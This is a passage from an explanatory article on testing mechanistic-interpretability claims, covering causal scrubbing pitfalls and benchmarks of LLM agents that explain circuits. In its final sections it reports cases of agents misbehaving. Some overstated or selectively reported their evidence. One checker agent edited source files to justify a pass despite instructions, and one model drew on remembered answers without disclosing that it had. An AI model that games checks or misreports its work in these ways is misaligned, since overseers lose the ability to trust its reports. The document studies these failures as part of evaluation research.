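A researcher who does not name the backups cannot make such a prediction. If removing one suspected backup has no effect, another may still be compensating. The claim that the head matters therefore cannot be tested until someone specifies what else to remove.

### The "previous-token head" that often attends elsewhere

Pythia-160M, a small open model, can also complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Researchers who described its circuit in 2024 labelled head 2.6 a "previous-token head". In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had a language model agent re-examine the circuit, and its experiments did not consistently show the head attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large text collection, and found that it attended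 most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Whether this refutes the label depends on what the label means:

| Meaning of "previous-token head" | What the 42% shows |
|---|---|
| On most text, the head attends most to the previous token | The claim is false |
| The head attends most to the previous token far more often than chance | The claim is probably true |
| The head attends to the previous token at the relevant positions in sentences about two names | Very little, because the texts were of another kind |
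| The head helps with the task by passing on what the previous token was | Very little, because attention weights do not reveal what later parts use |

On the second reading, 42% is a strong tendency, because random selection among 50 positions would pick the previous token 2% of the time. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the mismatch with the first reading, since the standard error would be about 4 percentage points if each example supplied one case.

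The count also depends on an auxiliary assumption about whether to include the first token of a text. Heads often put much of their attention on that token, whatever it is, so including it may make a head seem to attend to the previous token less often. The agent's attention tool ignores the first token and rescales the other weights, which is sensible, but the phrase "previous-token head" doesn't require it.

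The result is therefore strong evidence against the label as a general description of the head. Defending the narrower claim about sentences with two names would require separate evidence. One test would be to force the head to attend only to the previous token in those sentences. If the label describes what the head contributes there, the logit difference should hardly change.

Haklay and colleagues found a similar mismatch in LLaMA-7B, on a task that requires tracking which object is in which box. Earlier researchers had labelled a large group of heads as fetching the right object, but several did not do so consistently. A shared label can hide such exceptions, because a test of the whole group may succeed even if some heads do something else.

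### Precise hypotheses that are false and still pass

A precise account is easier to refute, but it can still pass a test when it is false. Redwood Research describes two ways this happens with causal scrubbing.

An account can appear complete even though it leaves out parts of the circuit, because the effects of helpful and harmful parts can cancel out. Suppose a model uses a rule of thumb that is sometimes misleading, and other parts of the model inhibit it. On inputs where the rule works, these inhibitory parts only make the output worse. Say the rule adds 3 to the logit difference, an undiscovered helpful part adds 1, and an inhibitory part subtracts 1, for a total of 3. To test an account that mentions only the rule, researchers run the other two parts on random inputs. If their contributions then average zero, the logit difference is still 3, and the test doesn't reveal the missing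 parts.

Scrubbing can also remove a harmful correlation. For example, two noise terms in a network's output might each be 1 or −1 and always equal. Their sum is then 2 or −2, so the noise adds 4 to the squared error. If the account lets the two terms come from different inputs, they cancel half the time and the noise adds only 2 on average. The account could then omit a useful part whose absence adds 2 to the error, and the total error would still match the original network's.

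Researchers have tested causal scrubbing on artificial graphs whose workings they knew, and it often did well. For a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order, they tested hypotheses with all 24 orders. The loss was lowest for the correct order and its equivalents, and it rose with the number of wrong steps in the hypothesis. But they also constructed cases in which false hypotheses recovered the full loss.

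In one case, the network adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number in the list is either 1 or −1. A false hypothesis claims that the network ignores this number, so scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Actual last number | Number that the network receives | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |

The four combinations are equally likely, so the average error is 2, the same as without scrubbing. Shuffling the answers gives an average error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Comparing the errors input by input reveals the problem, because scrubbing changes the error on individual inputs by 1 on average.

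In another case, the task is to compute exclusive or (XOR), but the network returns the first of its two inputs. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second. Either answer is right half of the time, so the average loss is 0.5 with or without scrubbing. Shuffled answers also give a loss of 0.5, so a researcher who checked this baseline first would notice that the score cannot be used to distinguish a correct account from one that explains nothing. Errors cancel more easily in networks that perform badly, because a false hypothesis can improve some of the answers.

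Scrubbing can even supply knowledge the network lacks. The method's developers imagine a network that has to guess the last bit of a scrambled number or say "I don't know" for no points. In easy rounds, a right guess gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess gains 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The network cannot unscramble numbers, so it guesses in easy rounds and says "I don't know" in hard ones, averaging 0.25 points.

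One false hypothesis is that the network computes the right answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing then replaces half of the hard inputs with easy ones on which the network happens to output that answer, which raises the average score to about 2.6 points. A researcher who required the scrubbed score to match the original would notice something wrong, but one who only checked that the score had not fallen would accept the hypothesis.

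One of causal scrubbing's developers later suggested treating it as a way to derive a strong prediction from an account. A false account can make a true prediction, so a good score does not prove the account true. He found it much harder to see how an account could be true if its prediction failed, though he was unsure how to judge middling scores.

### Letting an adversary add detail

Redwood Research proposes catching false hypotheses with an adversary who can make a hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes its score most. In the simplest version, the adversary adds a second hypothesis, and a swap is then allowed only if both hypotheses allow it.

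In the example with two noise terms, the adversary would require both terms to come from the same input. The noise would again add 4 to the squared error and the missing part would add 2, for a total of 6 instead of 4. In the example with the rule of thumb, the adversary would add the inhibitory part to the account. The logit difference would fall from 3 to 2, which shows that the account still leaves out something helpful.

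(Here, unlike with the bracket classifier, a more specific hypothesis permits fewer swaps, because it states more of what matters.)

This adversary would not expose the network whose answers are 2 too high. No matter how it restricts the swaps, 1 appears as often among the replacement numbers as among the actual numbers, so the average error remains 2. A stronger adversary could choose the worst permitted replacement. If it always substituted 1, the error would be 2 on half of the inputs and 4 on the rest, an average of 3.

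The proposal leaves other problems open. An adversary may need to rewrite the network in a form that conflicts with the original hypothesis, and the developers had no way to combine the two. They also expected that the explanations might be too complicated for people to read. A hypothesis that survives has been tested only against the additions that this adversary tried. The developers accept this limit and regard explanations of networks as defeasible, meaning that a later argument can overturn one that seemed good.

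### Rewriting "middle-layer heads help track the subject"

A researcher has to decide what nearly every word in this sentence means. In the version below, "subject" means whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and "track" means making that information available where the model predicts the verb. The numbers are illustrative, and a researcher would choose the actual values before running the test.

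| Choice | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small |
| Inputs | 500 new pairs such as "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees", with the second noun singular in half of the pairs and plural in the rest |
| Parts | The outputs of all 48 heads in layers 4 to 7 (counting from zero), at the last token |
| Replacement | The same heads' outputs on the other sentence in the pair |
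| Score | The shift in the logit difference between "have" and "has", as a share of the gap between the two untouched runs |
| Passing result | An average of at least 40%, and more than at least 95 of 100 random sets of 48 heads from the other layers |
| Failing result | An average below 20% |
| Further prediction | Making "teacher" plural in the replacement sentence, and leaving the subject alone, shifts the logit difference by less than 10% of the same gap |

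Suppose the logit difference averages 3 for plural subjects and −3 for singular ones, a gap of 6. If the swap lowers the difference from 3 to 1.5, the shift is 25% of the gap, and the researcher should report the result as undecided. If the swap lowers it only to 2.4, the shift is 10% and the claim fails. The researcher may then suspect that later heads compensate, but would have to name those heads and test the new claim on other sentences.

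The further prediction is needed because a head that passes on the number of any noun, not just the subject's, could also pass the main test. "Track" could also reasonably refer to an earlier step, such as moving the subject's number to the end of the clause, but that is a different hypothesis and needs its own row for parts and its own predicted result.

Joshi and colleagues recommend specifying three things for every claim of this kind. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question, here the average shift. The intervention class is the set of permitted changes, here the swaps between paired sentences. The equivalence class contains the hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Here it includes "these heads carry the subject's number" and "these heads carry a preference for one verb form", since both predict the same shift between "have" and "has". A researcher could distinguish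 them by testing other verbs, such as "sees" and "see".

They also note that questions such as "What does this head do?" usually leave the estimand, the quantity to be estimated, unstated. Two papers can both claim to have found a "mechanism" or a "circuit" and have measured different quantities. Even a passing result here would support only a claim about how these swaps affect sentences of this type.

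### The case for loose accounts

Writing out predictions takes time, and early in a project a researcher may not know enough to choose sensible ones. A loose account can still suggest where to look. The simple story about induction heads scored badly under causal scrubbing, but the researchers at Redwood Research needed it as a first version to refine.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a remark that every science begins with someone "just cataloguing rocks". They agree, but add that researchers must eventually build a theory. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they argue that the right level of precision depends on the purpose. A rough explanation may be enough for someone who wants to steer or monitor a model, while guarantees about a critical system require much more detail.

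This defence works for a loose account that its authors present as a guess. It works less well once other researchers cite the account as a finding, or use its labels as the correct answers when they evaluate new methods. The account's authors also have to state its purpose before the test. Otherwise, they can respond to a failed prediction by saying the account was only meant as a rough guide.

Researchers may have little incentive to take the next step. In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, Buck Shlegeris suggested why few people had built on causal scrubbing. He wrote that the method is moderately annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, in his view because they are unimpressive. He also thought that researchers in the field were not very focused on checking whether their explanations are faithful. Lawrence Chan, who also worked on the method, replied that people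 had used it with some success on very small models, but he agreed that it was not more widely adopted partly because it tends to give poor scores.

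## Can language model agents write and run these tests?

Language model agents can turn a claim about a component into an intervention and run it, but their tests often check only part of the claim. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a Python interpreter, and choose its next step based on the results. It faces the same choices as a person turning a written account into a testable hypothesis.

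An early example is MAIA (2024), which, according to Haklay and colleagues, showed that an agent can design its own experiments and use the results to refine its hypotheses. MAIA explained individual neurons and features. In 2026, two teams applied the same idea to circuit components.

### From observation to verdict

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, introduced an agent called HYVE (for "hypothesize, validate, explain"). It starts with a circuit that someone has already located and a few examples of the task's inputs and outputs. It then works through the components one at a time:

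1. Observe. The agent writes code to record activations or attention patterns, without intervening, and summarises what it finds.
2. State a hypothesis about what the component computes, at which positions, and what it contributes to later parts.
3. Plan an intervention, including the result to expect if the hypothesis is right.
4. Write and run the code, with up to five attempts.
5. Decide whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. An ambiguous result should count as a refutation. After a refutation the agent returns to step 2, for up to three hypotheses per component.

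Finally, the agent labels each component, describes its role in a sentence, and describes the task as a whole.

One of the networks outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "c x a" the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HYVE, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, observed that the first MLP layer's output differed greatly between "x" and the other letters (a distance of about 2.65) but hardly at all among the other letters (0.04 to 0.07). It hypothesised that the layer detects "x". To test this, it replaced the layer's output at an "x" with its output at another letter, and did the reverse. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, so the network behaved almost as if the letter itself had changed.

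### Circuits with known answers

Scoring such explanations requires knowing the correct ones. Khan and colleagues get them from Tracr, a compiler that converts short programs into transformers. The program determines what each component computes, so nobody has to interpret the network. However, compiled transformers have unrealistic weights, so InterpBench retrains them, using interchange interventions as part of the training. The training rewards each chosen component for behaving like its variable in the program and penalises any contribution from the other components. The resulting weights and activations are close to those of ordinary trained networks, and a table records which component implements which variable.

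Khan and colleagues annotated 84 of these networks, which do things like counting, sorting and matching. They contain 163 labelled components, 120 of them MLP layers and 43 attention heads. The average circuit has only two components, and the largest has ten. Each component has a written description and one of five labels:

| Label | Role | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Detects a property of one input | 15 |
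| Mapper | Transforms one input into another value | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

In this benchmark, the first three labels apply only to MLP layers and the other two only to heads. Someone who called every MLP layer a mapper and every head an aggregator would therefore be right 64% of the time without running anything. The four models scored between 67% and 79%:

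| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right description of the task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

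GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score. The models agreed well with human raters on a sample, and neither favoured its own answers enough to change the overall ranking. The written descriptions are probably the most informative measure, since they are harder to guess than labels. The best average was only 0.59, on a scale where a partly correct description earns 0.5.

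The score for describing the task is weaker evidence that an agent understood the mechanism. HYVE's instructions are to use the examples as well as the mechanism, and to give the examples priority if the two conflict. An agent can therefore describe the task correctly by recognising the pattern in a few inputs and outputs, even if its account of the circuit is wrong.

### Does the plan test the stated claim?

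Two human raters judged whether each plan could support or refute its hypothesis, on a sample of 17 components. They scored a plan 2 if it tested the whole claim, 1 if the test was indirect or incomplete, and 0 if it did not test the claim. A plan could score well even if its hypothesis was wrong.

One network labels each word as spam or not spam, so "Hi", "offer", "free" gives "not spam", "spam", "spam". Its first MLP layer checks each word on its own. The agent found large activations in this layer at every position, with a few neurons accounting for most of the activation. It hypothesised that the layer combines features of earlier words to detect spam patterns specific to certain positions.

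The plan was to patch the layer's activation at the spam words, set neuron 31 to its average, and look for a fall in performance. Performance should fall if the layer helps to detect spam in any way, so the plan tests whether the layer matters but doesn't test the claim about earlier words. An agent could test that claim by keeping "free" in place, changing only the words before it, and checking whether the layer's output at "free" changes. If the layer checks only the current word, its output should hardly change.

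A similar gap appeared in the network that computes the fraction of "x". A head in its second layer averages the first layer's signal over all positions so far, but the agent described it as attending mainly to positions with an "x". The agent planned to replace the head's output with its average, which would damage the result under either description. Forcing the head to attend equally to all positions would have distinguished the two. The extreme form of the agent's description, in which the head attends only to the "x", cannot be right because it would give 1 at the end of "c x a". Equal attention to the signals 0, 1 and 0 gives the correct 1/3.

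In both cases, the agent turned a claim about what a component computes into a test of whether the component matters. Ablation tests like these are easy to write, and most components in a located circuit pass them.

GPT-5.4's score of 1.71 means that most of its plans were sound, while Qwen-3-Coder's 0.71 means that its plans were typically incomplete or irrelevant. These scores are rough because the two raters agreed only modestly when scoring plans (a kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although they agreed closely on the final descriptions. Khan and colleagues used the lower of the two ratings for each plan.

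HYVE's plan template also doesn't require a pass mark or a statement of what result would count as a failure, both of which a formal hypothesis needs. It covers only what should appear if the hypothesis is correct, so the language model that wrote the hypothesis decides whether the numbers are good enough after seeing them.

### Code and missing interventions

GPT-5.4 had the best plans, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude. Common mistakes included arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions, and positions off by one because of the marker at the start of each sequence. GPT-5.4 often used up its attempts without reaching a supported hypothesis, which probably explains why its descriptions ranked only third.

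Khan and colleagues also measured what testing adds by stopping the agents before step 3 and keeping their first hypothesis. The share of tasks described correctly fell from 0.83 to 0.69 for Gemini, from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude, from 0.63 to 0.60 for GPT-5.4, and from 0.25 to 0.24 for Qwen. The last two differences are too small to mean much, since GPT-5.4's score varied by about 0.04 in repeated runs on part of the benchmark. Each agent therefore gets most of its score from its first hypothesis. Khan and colleagues rightly maintain that testing is still necessary, because a lucky guess scores the same as a tested explanation but readers have much less reason to believe it.

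An agent might not run interventions unless it is instructed to. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, 31 of the tasks with the same information but without HYVE's prescribed steps. It ran a causal intervention in only 15 of them. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. A reader could not have told from the task descriptions alone which ones were based on an intervention. Claude Code still described the task correctly as often as HYVE did with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.767 for both).

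### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark's networks learned to keep each variable in a designated component, which ordinary training doesn't encourage. As a more realistic case, Khan and colleagues used a circuit in Llama-3-8B that completes sums of the form "A+B+C=". They chose ten components and used their own interventions on 99 prompts to determine a reference role for each. Five heads carry the three numbers to the last position, and one MLP layer helps with the calculation. The other four look relevant but can be removed with little or no loss.

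The misleading signal in those four comes from the logit lens, which converts a component's output into logits as though it were the model's final output. When the lens is applied to the last MLP layer, the right answer is among the top five tokens on 57% of prompts, but zeroing that layer lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

Three human raters compared each agent's descriptions with the reference roles:

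| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini's descriptions were the best on the benchmark but the worst here, because it often treated such signals as evidence of a causal role. Ten components in one model are a small sample, but the reversal is a reason not to choose an agent by its benchmark score alone.

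The loop worked best in Claude's study of head 16.1. Claude first hypothesised that this head is a main route for the third number. Removing the head did not lower accuracy, so Claude rejected the hypothesis and proposed that the head is a backup for heads 15.3 and 15.31. If so, removing all three heads should lower accuracy more than removing only 15.3 and 15.31, and it did. In the researchers' own measurements, accuracy was 41% without 15.3 and 15.31 and 12% without all three.

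### Published circuits and remembered answers

Haklay and colleagues tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits that people had already explained. These were the circuit for Mary and John in two models, and the circuits for greater-than comparisons, acronyms, the colours of objects, and the contents of boxes. The agent could inspect attention patterns, use the logit lens and patch activations. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, then grouped components with similar roles. Another language model, GPT-5, matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

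For comparison, the researchers ran a fixed set of experiments and gave Claude all the results at once. This single-pass system could not choose or revise an experiment, but it did about as well as the agent. Both matched the published accounts often but not consistently.

The agent designed sensible tests. For head 9.9, one of the name movers, it tried sentences with three people, with companies instead of people, and with verbs other than "gave". It concluded that the head carries structural information rather than the identity of a name, because patching did not transfer specific names. But its own logit-lens results showed that the head's output strongly favoured the particular name it attended to. Other name movers were still supplying the original name during the patch, which may be why patching did not transfer the new one.

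Agreement with a published account may also come from memory. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the circuit for Mary and John, it listed many of the heads by layer and number, and described their roles, without running an experiment. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task and usually avoided the published terms, so reading its explanations would not have revealed that it already knew the circuit. For the circuit that tracks boxes, Claude said it knew of no such result but still guessed an algorithm broadly similar to the published one. Such guesses are easier when only a few circuits are well known.

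To find out whether the systems used their evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into the real ones:

reported result = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result.

At α = 0 the results are real, and at α = 1 they are completely scrambled. Both systems' descriptions of the heads in the circuit for Mary and John stayed about as accurate as α rose to 0.7, but were much less accurate above that. Scrambling would not have affected a system that only recited the published answer, so memory cannot fully explain the systems' accuracy.

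The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the right name, the report still shows 0.36 there at α = 0.6, plus whatever the scrambling adds. A careful reader could still find the real peak if the scrambled one falls in different places on different prompts. But the model could also use memory to help it recognise a faint pattern. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding two networks for the Mary and John task from their benchmark.

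The published answers can also be wrong. The "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M is one doubtful label. Another belongs to head 14.13, which is among the heads said to fetch the right object from a box but attended most to that object in only 2% of 500 examples. An agent that described this head accurately might lose points for contradicting the published answer.

### Scoring by swapping weights

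Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. They swapped the query and key weights separately from the value and output weights. The distance between two heads is

distance = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much a swap changes the model's next-token probabilities. The researchers then used a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, to check whether heads were closer to their own group than to others. A head whose average distance is 0.2 to its own group and 0.5 to the nearest other group scores (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6.

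| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups always scored higher than random ones, and in four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores also tended to match the published groups more closely. The score may therefore help a researcher choose among an agent's runs, which varied a lot in their results.

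The method applies only to attention heads, and it scores the grouping without using the descriptions. An agent that grouped the name movers correctly but described them as detecting punctuation would get full credit. If two heads do the same job in different layers but read differently encoded inputs, swapping them would make them look unrelated. If neither head affects the output much, they will look alike whatever they compute. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

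### Checking claims against code and data

An agent can also check whether a study's code runs the experiment that its report describes. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent on Claude Code to do this. It reads a study's plan, report, code and data, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings extend to new models or inputs. They applied it to 30 interpretability studies, 20 by agents and 10 by people.

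More than 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check, often because of broken code or missing files, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. In one replication of the Mary and John circuit, an agent reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another agent claimed to have found an important circuit, but ablating it did only 0.73 times as much damage as a random ablation. A third agent scored its circuit on only the first 20 examples without mentioning this. The correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset.

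MechEvalAgent agreed with human judges on over 80% of checks, but on about 45% when it could not run code. It found 67 of the 87 failures the judges found, plus 51 they missed. Those 51 may overstate its advantage, because it ran three times and a failure in any run counted, while one person judged each study once. The judges rated its assessments highly, but they had also helped write the paper.

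An agent that checks other agents' work evidently needs to be checked as well. People found 20 failures that the checker missed, including one where an agent had reported a neuron's effect on a single translation task as if it were an average over all the tasks. In early runs, the checker also sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Stricter prompts and file restrictions mostly stopped this.

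### Later systems

The models in these studies are no longer the newest. The four that Khan and colleagues tested did not include Claude Opus 4.7 or the flagship models released later in 2026. Coding errors are the weakness most likely to have shrunk since. It is unclear whether newer models also write better plans, since GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans but the least reliable code.

*Mechanist* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7 and divides the work among several agents, one of which proposes hypotheses from a database of earlier findings. It also provides a library of 32 interpretability methods for the experiments. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests agents on research with sparse autoencoders. More tools do not guarantee better results, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work in which activation oracles, a newer tool for examining a model's internals, gave interpretability agents no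 clear advantage.
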